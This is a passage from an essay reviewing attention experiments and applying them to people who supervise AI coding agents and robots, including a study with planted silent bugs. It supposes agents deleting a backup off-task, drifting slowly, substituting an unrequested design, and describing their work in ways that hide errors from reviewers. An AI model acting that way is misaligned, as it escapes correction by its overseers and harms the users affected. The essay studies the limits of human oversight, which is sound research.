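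A slower key press could mean that people started their response late, without interrupting anything. Horstmann (2006), in *Latency and duration of the action interruption in surprise*, therefore had people tap two keys alternately, about ten times a second, while new objects appeared on the screen without warning. Seventy-eight per cent of participants stopped tapping. They did so after 214 milliseconds on average, too soon for a deliberate decision according to the model, and resumed about a second later.

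People may also need enough time to check what they saw. Reisenzein and colleagues describe an experiment by Horstmann and Becker in which an unexpected display lasted only a tenth of a second. Most participants said they had seen it, but it neither slowed their responses nor drew their attention. An error message that flashes past in an agent's log may not interrupt anyone for the same reason.

### Wrong answers that fit

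All these experiments used changes that anyone could see on the screen, whereas a refund bug produces a billing page that looks like any other. The closest laboratory equivalent is the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson described in 1981. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know the Ark was Noah's.

*Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) describes how these experiments usually work. Participants answer general-knowledge questions, some of which contain a wrong name or word. The experimenter tells them to answer the properly phrased questions and to say "wrong" or "can't say" if they spot a problem. They often take a knowledge test afterwards so that researchers can exclude people who never knew about Noah.

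Büttner also tabulates two decades of results from this research. In Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, people answered 52.3 per cent of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, though there were only four such questions. When the researchers reworded the questions as true-or-false statements, the figure fell to 26.5 per cent. Ignorance explains little of the effect. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) cites a later experiment in which excluding the cases where people failed the knowledge test lowered the rate only from 54 to 52 per cent.

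Whether people notice a wrong word depends most on how close it is in meaning to the right one. Moses and Noah are both male leaders from the Bible, and people are much more likely to object if the question names Nixon instead. Beucler and colleagues describe one explanation, partial matching, in which people check only whether a sentence roughly fits what they remember and look more closely only if it does not. A similar sound seems to matter less. Erickson and Mattson found that people missed the error 13.5 per cent of the time when the names merely sounded alike, and nearly all of those misses came from one of the four items, where 53 per cent of people missed it.

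People can also miss an error because it fits the rest of the scene. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. When the question was about a bicycle crash, 73 to 93 per cent noticed that survivors should not be buried, depending on the wording. For a plane crash, only 26 to 46 per cent did. Both questions contain the same error, but people associate plane crashes with burials, so the plane question seems more natural.

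The refund bug is easy to miss for the same reason. A total of $40 is ordinary for a gym member, and the member did pay $40. A function that ignores refunds may also be almost identical to one that subtracts them. By contrast, somebody would probably object to a total of minus four million dollars.

Warning people about errors helps, but they still miss many of them. Reder and Kusbit (1991) told participants to look out for wrong words, yet in their first experiment people still answered about a third of the distorted questions as if they were sound. Participants did better and worked faster when the researchers told them to ignore the distortions and answer the intended question. In an experiment by van Jaarsveld and colleagues (1997), people answered distorted questions as if they were sound 18.3 per cent of the time when instructions stressed accuracy, compared with 32.9 per cent when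 instructions balanced accuracy and speed.

Directing attention to the error itself can have a larger effect. When Brédart and Modolo (1988) put the wrong name in an emphasised position, as in "It was Moses who...", people accepted 9.2 per cent of the statements, compared with 34.1 per cent when the emphasis fell on another part of the sentence. A tool that highlighted the refund line might help a developer in the same way, but it would first have to identify where an error was likely. Emphasis may also make people more likely to object whether or not there is an error. In Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), people who studied sentences with the crucial word in capitals before the test caught more distortions but also rejected more sound questions.

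These percentages don't estimate h, the noticing probability, for software. Trivia questions take seconds to read, while a developer may spend an hour on a function. Büttner also found that people rated sentences of this type quite differently from sentences in ordinary writing. But the effect of similarity probably carries over to code and office work, because a reviewer with hundreds of lines to read must also rely on rough matches.

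Some people who fall for the illusion seem to sense that something is off. Beucler and colleagues asked participants for a first answer under time pressure, while a second task occupied their minds. Participants could then take as long as they liked before answering again, and they rated their confidence. Those who missed the distortion were less confident than they were on sound questions, even in their first answers. Others spotted it immediately. A developer who felt only a slight doubt of this kind might well stay silent.

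### When an explanation ends the matter

Strong surprise often makes people investigate. Reisenzein and colleagues describe experiments in which participants rated photographs of faces, the last of which was a picture of themselves that the experimenters had taken secretly. Most said they had searched for an explanation, and most either looked around for the hidden camera or asked the experimenter about it. People who rely on surprise to catch errors hope for this kind of reaction.

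What happens next depends on the explanation the person finds. Foster and Keane (2015) propose that surprise itself is mainly a sense of how hard an event is to explain. They found that people rated an unexpected event as less surprising when that kind of event had familiar explanations, when the researchers supplied part of an explanation, or when participants had to come up with an explanation themselves.

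Reisenzein and colleagues doubt that surprise consists of difficulty in explaining an event. In one experiment, people were more surprised when more features of a display had changed, although the explanation, that the experimenter had changed it, was equally easy to find each time. In another, children found a change much harder to explain than adults did but were no more surprised by it. People can also have difficulty explaining something without being surprised, for example when they are stuck on a maths puzzle. The researchers suggest that an explanation lowers surprise in the ordinary way, by making the event seem more probable.

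Foster and Keane had considered this and rejected it, partly because people in many of their scenarios would have had no prior expectation for the event to contradict. They also found no reliable relationship between surprise and judged probability in three of their four sets of scenarios. Reisenzein and colleagues reply that people can form the expectation afterwards, and that each of these correlations rested on only six scenarios. They add that a replication with 72 people found strong correlations between surprise and unexpectedness.

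On both accounts, a ready explanation reduces surprise, and neither requires the explanation to be true. This matters to someone supervising an agent, because coding agents commonly describe their work when they hand it over. If the gym's agent wrote that the page shows "gross charges", the developer might find the $40 total less odd, even if the gym had asked for net charges. The experiments used short written scenarios, so they don't measure how strongly an agent's explanation of its own work affects its reviewers.

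A person can also be fully surprised by an event and still keep the belief it contradicted. Clinical psychologists, including Rief and Panitz, call this cognitive immunisation. Someone with depression who expects to fail, and then does well in a test, may decide that the test was easy or the examiner kind, and go on expecting to fail. A developer who trusts an agent could likewise blame a wrong total on stale test data or a page that has not refreshed, and so accept the function despite having seen the error and reacted to it.

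Alternatively, the developer might conclude that the page simply displays refunds this way. The next wrong total would then fit the developer's revised schema, making another surprise less likely. Immunisation still allows for a later surprise because it leaves trust in the agent intact, but the agent gets no correction in either case.

### Reading the reaction instead of waiting for a report

Some researchers have tried to make corrections effortless by having machines detect people's reactions from their brain activity. An error-related potential is a brief change in the brain's electrical activity after a person makes or sees an error. Electrodes on the scalp record it, and a classifier trained on earlier recordings estimates whether a new recording contains one. In 2017, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues used these signals to let a robot reverse its choice between two targets while a person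 watched. That year, Kim and colleagues used them as a reward to teach a robot what a person's gestures meant. The brain signal replaced a button press, but the person still had to see what the robot did and know that it was wrong.

Cameras are less intrusive than electrodes. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people as they watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care how it did. The researchers told participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research, and did not ask them to teach the taxi.

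To find out how much the faces revealed, six of the researchers watched the recordings alongside a version of the game that hid each object's identity, and tried to rank the three objects by value. They scored 0.21 on average, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the score expected from guessing. That corresponds to putting about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order, against 50 per cent by chance. Only the best of the six, who scored 0.57, did significantly better than chance after a correction for multiple tests.

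Cui and colleagues then trained a neural network to estimate rewards from facial movements and head motion. It could rank the events in the taxi game from recorded faces, and an agent improved its driving using live reactions. The network also worked to some extent when the task was changed to a robot arm sorting cans for recycling. Its training labels came from the game's scoring, so they covered every event, including any that left the viewer's face unchanged.

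In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, train an agent to play the video game Infinite Mario by pressing keys for good and bad behaviour. Trainers give less feedback as training goes on, and the researchers hoped that facial expressions could make up for the decline. They told some visitors that their expressions would also train the agent, but only the key presses did, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult in a busy museum.

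Afterwards, the researchers trained a model to predict from a visitor's face whether a key press was positive or negative, and showed in a simulation that an agent could learn from these predictions alone. The predictions were more accurate for visitors who thought their faces counted, because those visitors tended to exaggerate their expressions. Someone absorbed in their own work would presumably be harder to read. The model also learned only from faces recorded while people were pressing a key, so it had no examples of a person who frowned without pressing one, the case where reading faces would help most.

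More recently, the Err@HRI competitions of 2024 and 2025 asked teams to detect robots' errors from recordings of people interacting with them.

Faces are a poor guide to surprise in particular. In *Facial Expressions in Response to a Highly Surprising Event* (Schützwohl and Reisenzein, 2011), 60 students listened to a story in a laboratory while assistants turned the corridor outside into a small room with bright green walls. The students walked out into it and rated their surprise at 8.14 out of 10 on average, but only 5 per cent showed the full expression of raised eyebrows, widened eyes and an open mouth. In earlier experiments with 220 people, between 4 and 25 per cent showed any part of it, although most participants believed their surprise had been obvious. Networks like the one Cui and colleagues trained can also use smiles, nods and eye-rolls, but a smile can mean amusement or frustration,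 and a reaction may come late, before the event, or in response to something else in the room.

Even a perfect surprise detector could not distinguish an agent's errors from unexpectedly good work. Reisenzein and colleagues report that pleasant and unpleasant pictures were equally surprising when they appeared unexpectedly, and they regard surprise itself as neutral. Other psychologists think surprise always starts out unpleasant, and some people do frown at first when something unexpected happens. Training an agent to avoid such frowns would therefore discourage good but unusual work, as other false alarms do.

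A machine that reads reactions removes only the last of the six steps between an error and a correction, in which the person acts. If every step succeeds nine times in ten, reading each reaction perfectly would raise h from 0.53 to 0.59. A less reliable machine could do harm. In the worked example, the developer notices 85 of 200 errors in 1,000 actions. Suppose a camera flags 80 per cent of those 85 actions and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the other 915. It would flag 68 errors that the developer noticed and about 92 actions that drew no reaction. The developer missed a refund bug in 95 of those 915 actions, and the camera would flag these no more often than correct work.

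The doubts that Beucler and colleagues measured suggest one way sensors could do better. If a half-noticed error changes a person's face or brain activity, a machine might detect a doubt too weak to make the person press a button, and h would rise for such errors. The person would still have to read the wrong word and know the right one. A sensor would find no doubt in a developer who has not opened the billing page or does not know that the gym gives refunds.

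## Experiments on missed events, missed changes and rare errors

A developer who has the billing page open and knows that the gym gives refunds can still miss a wrong total. People regularly miss large things in plain view. Psychologists have measured how often this happens when the thing is unexpected, when it changes out of sight and when it is rare.

### A gorilla among the players

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible but unexpected thing while attending to something else. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, showed people a 75-second video of two three-player teams, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs. Each viewer silently counted one team's passes or, in a harder version, kept separate counts of its bounce passes and passes through the air. After about 45 seconds, a woman carrying an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla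 suit walked through the middle of the game and was on screen for five seconds.

Viewers then wrote down their counts and answered four questions, from whether they had noticed anything unusual to whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen. Of the 192 viewers, 46 per cent had missed the gorilla or the woman. In half of the videos, the researchers laid separate films over each other, which made everyone look partly transparent. Of the viewers who watched these, 58 per cent missed the event, compared with 33 per cent of those who watched videos filmed normally. Across both types of video, the harder counting task raised the miss rate from 36 to 55 per cent.

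Each combination of video and task had only twelve viewers, so the figures for single conditions are rough. In the normally filmed gorilla video, seven of the twelve people who made the simple count of the white team's passes missed the gorilla, compared with two of the twelve who counted the black team's passes. In another version, the gorilla stopped, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and six of another twelve people counting the white team's passes missed it.

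Looking in the right place did not ensure that viewers noticed the intruder, which more than once crossed the path of the ball or of a player handling it. Viewers had to follow both to count. People who made more counting errors were only slightly more likely to notice the intruder (a correlation of 0.15). Practice at counting may help. In an earlier experiment that Simons and Chabris describe, 6 of 28 people noticed a woman with an umbrella on their first attempt at a similar task, compared with 48 per cent of people who had practised on two other videos. People who watched without any task always noticed her.

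Whether viewers noticed the unexpected event also depended heavily on what they were looking for. Across all the gorilla videos, 58 per cent of those who followed the black team noticed the black gorilla, against 27 per cent of those who followed the white team. The woman with the umbrella wore pale colours unlike either team's, and both groups noticed her about equally often. Most and colleagues (2005) summed up this pattern in their title, *What You See Is What You Set*. People adopt an attentional set, a readiness for things with certain features, and tend to miss unexpected things that lack them.

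In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap. Participants counted how often squares of one colour, black or white, bounced off the edges of a box, while an unexpected black or white shape crossed the screen for five seconds. When the shape was the colour they were following, 29 per cent missed it, compared with 87 per cent when it was the other colour.

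The gym's agent might delete an old backup while it repairs the billing function. A developer watching the log for red error messages has an attentional set for red text, but the line about the backup is white, like the hundreds of lines the developer is ignoring. The developer would not miss this off-task side effect for lack of knowledge, since anyone who read the line would object.

Telling people that something unexpected may happen helps less than one might hope, because they look for the same surprise as before. *But Did You See the Gorilla*, by Simons, describes a sequel to the gorilla video for viewers who already knew about the gorilla. They watched for it so intently that they overlooked other unexpected events. A developer whose agent once deleted a backup may likewise watch for deleted backups and miss other errors.

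### Experts looking for something else

Professionals can also miss unexpected things in the kind of material they look at every day. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The last set included a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it, although an eye tracker showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

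Expertise helped a little, since none of the untrained people who did the same task saw the gorilla. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) notes that skilled basketball players were also more likely than novices to notice the gorilla in the original video, but argues that expertise can sometimes increase inattentional blindness. Experts know more precisely what to look for, so they may have a narrower attentional set.

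*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five such studies in radiology. Some used medically important findings, such as a large breast mass, rather than something like the gorilla, which a radiologist could ignore without harming a patient. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, a paper mainly about similar omissions by AI models, cites a case in which eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

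Radiologists have long had to catch unexpected problems in routine images, and they do it largely by searching for them rather than relying on surprise. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (2019), they train to detect incidental findings, meaning problems other than the one the doctor asked about. They know what these look like, may have search routines for them and "would not typically stumble on a finding by chance". A developer who waits to notice something odd in an agent's log has no such routine.

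Nearly all of these experiments used pictures, whereas agents' logs are mostly text. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) devised a text version in which physicians interpreted four radiology reports. One report contained either a medical finding in the wrong place or a line from the television series *Doctor Who*. Researchers could plant a misplaced action in an agent's log in much the same way.

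### Not seeing and not saying

All these miss rates depend on what people say afterwards, and someone may say "no" after seeing something. Signal detection theory separates failing to see something from seeing it and still saying "no". It assumes that each case gives the observer some evidence that something is there, and that the amount varies by chance, so some correct code looks more suspicious than some wrong code. The observer says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion.

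Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from wrong work and the average evidence from right work, measured in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it from the hit rate H, the share of errors that the person reports, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of right work that the person wrongly reports:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. The criterion is

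c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

which is zero for someone with no leaning either way and positive for someone who leans towards "no".

Take three invented reviewers of the gym's code:

| Reviewer | Errors caught (H) | Right work rejected (F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Tired | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Reluctant | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |

The tired reviewer and the reluctant reviewer both miss 31 per cent of errors. The tired reviewer has trouble telling good code from bad and needs rest or clearer information. The reluctant reviewer can tell them apart as well as the alert one but wants more evidence before objecting. Encouraging the reluctant reviewer to object when less certain would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms. Distinguishing the two reviewers requires their false-alarm rates as well as their miss rates, and measuring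 false alarms requires work that is known to be correct.

Earlier experiments on inattentional blindness usually showed the unexpected object to every participant, so they could not measure how often people report noticing something when nothing unusual appeared. Nartker and colleagues ran five experiments with more than 25,000 people in total, and in three of them some participants were shown nothing unusual before being asked whether they had noticed anything. In the largest, 71 per cent of those shown an extra shape said they had noticed something, as did 7 per cent of those not shown one. Those rates give a d′ of 2.0 and a criterion of 0.45, almost exactly the values for the reluctant reviewer. As a group, people in these experiments were biased towards saying they had noticed nothing.

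Some people who say they noticed nothing still retain information about the unexpected object. In the first experiment, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared to one side. Of the 29 per cent who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 63.6 per cent then picked the correct side, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Even those highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group. Nartker and colleagues take this as evidence that inattention may weaken awareness without abolishing it.

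The result matters a good deal for theories of consciousness, but it is less reassuring for someone who relies on surprise to notice an agent's errors. If each of those people had either known the side or guessed, 27 per cent would have known and 73 per cent would have guessed. In the largest experiment, where the shape stayed on screen for five seconds, people who denied seeing it had a d′ of 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for its shape, equivalent to an unbiased person answering about 52 and 55 per cent of such questions correctly. These figures are averages over thousands of people who answered once each, so they don't show which individuals knew anything.

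More pointed questions do not seem to draw out many more reports either. In the experiment by Simons and Chabris, only one person who said "no" to the first question said "yes" to a later one, even though the last question named the gorilla. Among the six steps from an error to a correction, Nartker and colleagues place some of the failures at judging and acting instead of noticing, but the agent gets no correction in either case.

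### Changes that happen out of sight

Change blindness is the failure to notice that something has changed between one view and the next. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, alternated two versions of a photograph that differed in one respect. An object might vanish, move or turn from blue to red. Each version appeared for about a quarter of a second, followed by a blank grey screen for 80 milliseconds, and the cycle repeated for up to a minute. Each experiment had ten participants and used 48 photographs. The participants knew that every photograph contained a change and pressed a key when they found it.

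The researchers had asked five other people to describe each photograph briefly, to separate important from unimportant parts of the scenes. People needed 4.7 seconds on average to find a change in something that at least three of the five had mentioned, and 10.9 seconds for something that none had mentioned, although those changes covered a larger area. A few changes took more than 50 seconds. Without the blank screens, people found the changes in 0.9 seconds on average, and the importance of the object no longer made a difference.

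Rensink and colleagues attribute the difference to what draws attention. A change normally produces a flicker of motion at one spot, which attracts the eye. A blank screen makes the whole picture flicker, so people have to check the scene item by item, starting with whatever interests them. They found the change much faster when a word on the screen named the changing object beforehand, so the objects were easy enough to see.

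Someone who closes a billing page, lets an agent work and then reopens the page is seeing it after a very long blank. Programmers have a good remedy, a tool that marks every line that differs between two versions of a file. It makes changes in code easier to notice, roughly as removing the blank did for changes in the photographs. But it shows only differences in the files it compares. A marked line in the billing function doesn't show that two hundred members' statements now look different, and few people run such a comparison on a spreadsheet, an inbox or a shelf that a robot has just tidied.

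People can miss a change even when they are dealing with someone in person. Simons and a colleague tested this in 1998 on the campus of Cornell University. An experimenter with a map asked a passer-by for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between them, and behind the door a second experimenter took the first one's place. The two men differed in height, voice and clothing. Only 7 of 15 passers-by noticed that they were talking to a different person.

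All seven who noticed were students of about the experimenters' age. The researchers suspected that the older passers-by had seen the experimenter only as "a student", so they repeated the test on twelve students with the two men dressed as construction workers. This time only four noticed. One woman who missed the change said she had just seen a construction worker and had not taken in the individual. A developer may likewise register "a statement with a total at the bottom" and remember no detail that would reveal a missing line. The samples are tiny, but the experiment makes it hard to blame change blindness on artificial displays.

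It is less clear why people miss changes. Rensink and colleagues proposed that a new view overwrites whatever people did not attend to in the old one. Simons and Rensink later cautioned that missing a change does not prove the old view was lost, since a person might retain both views and never compare them. The difference matters somewhat in practice, because a supervisor who has kept the old view could still find the change if something prompted a comparison.

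### Changes too slow to see

People can also miss a change in full view if it happens slowly enough. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, turned pairs of photographs into 12-second films in which one object gradually faded in or out. Eleven people, who knew that an object would appear or disappear, watched each film and then clicked where the change had occurred. They found 64 per cent of the changes. Thirteen others saw the first photograph for 11 seconds, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the second photograph. They found 57 per cent, which was not significantly different statistically. When nine people saw one photograph replace the other instantly, without a blank, they found 97 per cent.

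Objects that disappeared were about as easy to find as objects that appeared. In a second experiment, where an object changed colour, people found fewer gradual changes than changes hidden by a blank screen. In a later experiment by other researchers, the expression on a face changed gradually within a single trial. Only 15 per cent of observers saw the change, although people usually watch facial expressions closely.

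An agent that learns from its users may drift in this way. Suppose each new version of the gym's agent rounds members' fees up slightly more often than the last. No version differs enough from the one before for anyone to notice, and the developer, who gets used to each version, never compares the current statements with those of a year ago. Going from the experiment's 12 seconds to a year is a large extrapolation. Over a year, people have far more time to forget the original, but old statements also remain on file for anyone to compare with the new ones. The experiment supports the idea that a slow change gives no signal of its own, but it doesn't show how large a drift would have to become before a gym member complained.

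People are also poor judges of how much they would notice. Levin and colleagues (2000) described changes from earlier experiments and asked people whether they would have seen them. Most thought they would, even for changes that hardly anyone had detected. The researchers called this "change blindness blindness."

A later paper, *Change blindness blindness*, compared people who were searching for changes with people who were not. Those who were not searching missed more changes, especially in complex scenes, but participants asked to predict the results expected both groups to do equally well. Supervisors who rely on surprise to catch errors are also not searching, and the scenes they watch are complex. A company that set its oversight by asking developers how likely they were to notice a faulty refund would therefore overestimate h, the probability of noticing.

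### Defending a choice one did not make

In the experiments described so far, people who missed a change had no reason to care how things were before. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people notice when they get something other than what they chose. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain why. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

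Participants spotted only 13 per cent of these swaps at the time. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. The rest explained a choice they had not made, and some gave reasons that could only apply to the face in their hand, such as liking the earrings when the woman they had picked wore none. The researchers call this choice blindness. When they described such an experiment to participants who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have detected the swap.

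Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) got a similar result with a survey on moral questions, which matter more to most people than strangers' faces do and so are a closer comparison to a programmer's requirements. When participants turned the page over, part of it stuck to the back of the clipboard, which reversed the meaning of two statements they had already rated. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many then argued for the opposite of their original view.

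Suppose the developer approves a plan to subtract refunds from each member's total, but the agent books them as credit towards next month instead. A developer with choice blindness might accept this and even explain why credit is the better solution. For an agent that learns from its users, this is worse than silence, which earned a reward of zero in the earlier worked example, because the developer praises the wrong version and argues for it. A written record of the original request would reveal the swap only if someone reread it.

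### Errors that hardly ever occur

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a tendency called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures, a little like X-rays of luggage, for a tool among other objects. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. They missed 16 per cent when one picture in ten contained a tool and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see.

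People miss rare targets partly because they get used to finding nothing and stop searching sooner, and partly because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target. In further experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people who missed more rare targets also raised fewer false alarms, as the reluctant reviewer does, while their sensitivity hardly changed.

Raising the criterion can be sensible. Suppose the alert reviewer, with a d′ of 2, checks 1,000 functions, ten of which are wrong. With the criterion at zero, this reviewer would miss about two errors and reject 157 good functions. The criterion that minimises total mistakes is far higher. With that criterion, the reviewer would miss nine of the ten errors but reject hardly any good functions, making fewer than 10 mistakes instead of 159. A criterion of zero would be best only if a missed error were about a hundred times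 as bad as a needless objection. A developer who lets rare errors pass may therefore be behaving reasonably, given the disruption that objecting would cause, but the agent will still learn that the errors were fine.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered a less worrying explanation. When nearly every picture calls for the answer "no", people start pressing that key almost automatically and may realise a moment too late that they have just seen a target. When the researchers gave people a second key to correct their previous answer, most of the prevalence effect disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then tried the correction key with more realistic pictures of luggage. People used it but still missed many of the rare targets.

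Both results can be right, because a correction key helps someone who saw the target but pressed the wrong button, not someone who gave up the search too early. For an agent's supervisor, the equivalent would be a short period in which to withdraw an approval. That would help a developer who clicks "accept" and then sees the crash report, but not someone who never saw anything wrong with the refund.

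The effect also occurs among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Cancer remained rare in that workload, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cases. When radiologists later read only those 100 mammograms, they missed 12 per cent of the cancers, though this time they also knew that they were taking part in an experiment.

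If h falls as errors become rarer, corrections overstate an agent's progress. On the figures for the luggage-like pictures, if an agent's error rate dropped from 50 to 1 per cent, errors would fall by a factor of 50 but corrections would fall by a factor of 66. This distortion is modest compared with the gap between crashes and refund bugs in the worked example. It is more serious for whoever has to deal with the remaining errors, because the share that goes unnoticed would more than quadruple.

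The robot-arm experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests the opposite, since people let a smaller share of failures pass when the robot was good than when it was poor. But even the good robot was on course to fail in a quarter of its trials, which is not rare by the standards of luggage screening. The experiment doesn't show whether high expectations still make errors more surprising when an agent fails once in a thousand actions without any outward sign.

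### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, radar operators missed more signals the longer they had been on duty. Mackworth (1948) reproduced the problem with a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. Psychologists call this drop in detection over time the vigilance decline.

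The drop occurred mostly in the first hour and was smaller than the effect of colour in the bouncing-squares experiment. Later researchers found that much of this kind of decline comes from observers adopting a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Parasuraman (1979) found that sensitivity also falls when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a standard held in memory. Someone who approves an agent's actions one after another while trying to remember what the gym asked for is doing this kind of task. Mackworth's observers also had nothing else to do and knew exactly what they were looking for, and few people who supervise agents have either advantage.

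### From brief visual tasks to agents

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and used pictures that people could not go back to. A developer can scroll up, run a test or ask a colleague, which ought to lower the miss rate, but only once something gives them a reason to look again. The experiments' miss rates therefore don't carry over to people checking an agent's work. The conditions that raise or lower those rates are a better guide, because several of these conditions have the same effect across very different tasks.

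Researchers have begun to test some of these effects on people who supervise robots and AI systems, but most of the links in the table are extrapolations.

| Finding | Matching agent error | Example | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentional blindness | Off-task side effect | The agent deletes a backup while the developer checks the totals. | Extrapolation from ball-game videos and medical images |
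| Change blindness | Omission | The new statement no longer has a line for refunds. | Partly tested: Dissanayake and colleagues planted an omission in code for programmers to find, but did not test a change between two views |
| Blindness to gradual change | Slow drift | Each version of the agent rounds fees up a little more often. | Extrapolation from 12-second films |
| Choice blindness | Substitution | The agent books refunds as credit, and the developer defends the idea. | Extrapolation from photographs and a paper survey |
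| Prevalence effect | Rare failure | One statement in a thousand is wrong. | Tested with a robot arm, with the opposite result, but at failure rates of 25 and 75 per cent |
| Vigilance decline | Any error late in a long session | The developer approves the sixtieth action without reading it. | Extrapolation from watching a dial |

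## Experiments in which people supervise robots and AI systems

Most of the evidence in that table comes from photographs, films and dials. In a smaller group of experiments, people work with a coding agent, a diagnostic program or a robot arm whose mistakes the researchers planned in advance. Because they know how many errors there were, the researchers can measure the noticing probability h, which nobody can work out from corrections alone.

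### Programmers and a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues, who planted the refund bug, asked 36 programmers to each produce six short Python functions with the help of a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's first versions was correct, one contained a visible error and one contained a silent error. The visible error made a set of automatic checks fail, and a comment explained what was wrong. Code with the silent error passed the same checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

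Participants had to pass the checks before handing in a function, so they could not overlook a visible error. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality, and a brief listed everything the function had to do. Even so, they fixed the silent error in only 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second.

The refund bug was the easiest of the six silent errors. Participants fixed it 75 per cent of the time, but fixed the hardest error, in a task called Conflicts, only 8 per cent of the time. In the worked example, the developer catches 5 per cent of refund bugs, which is far too low for programmers in this laboratory but about right for the hardest error. If the developer caught 75 per cent of the silent errors, five rounds of training on the corrections would reduce them from 100 to 3 per 1,000 actions, whereas 77 would remain if the developer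 caught 8 per cent.

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the function met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79 per cent) where they had failed to fix the silent error. Their average confidence in the first round was 4.12 when they had failed and 4.30 when they had succeeded. In the second round it was 3.94 and 4.22. On these figures, a company that asked users how sure they were of each approval, in order to give the confident ones more weight in training, would learn very little about which approvals were mistaken.

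Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more useful. The sixteen people who fixed one of their silent errors and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But the ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's work across tasks, since people who generally called themselves thorough did not check more than others did. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the error.

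### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 tasks with a silent error. Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of them, so few of the misses were due to laziness.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
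| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the error, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

In the billing task, a careful participant might have tested a cancelled charge, because the brief mentioned them. The function handled cancelled charges correctly, so this test would not have revealed the refund bug. One participant said they had run the tests and the checks and assumed the solution was correct because both passed. Others asked the agent to write the tests or handle the edge cases. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover, but an agent that left refunds out of the function may well leave them out of the tests.

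In about four-fifths of the missed cases, participants never produced output that exposed the error, so only the code could have surprised them. When they did have such output on the screen, they recognised the error in 30 of 35 cases (86 per cent), close to the 80 per cent that the worked example assumes for crashes. But most had chosen the test themselves with a requirement in mind, so they had some idea of what the answer should be, which gave them an advantage over someone who happens to glance at a wrong total.

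An agent would receive slightly more corrections than the number of repaired functions suggests, because somebody who recognises an error but fails to repair it would probably still complain to the agent. Participants recognised the error in the 30 cases just mentioned and found two more by inspecting and editing the code, for a total of 32 of 71 (45 per cent). This figure is an average over six errors that the researchers chose, in tasks where a third of the functions contained a silent error. The prevalence effect suggests that people would miss a larger share if such errors were rare.

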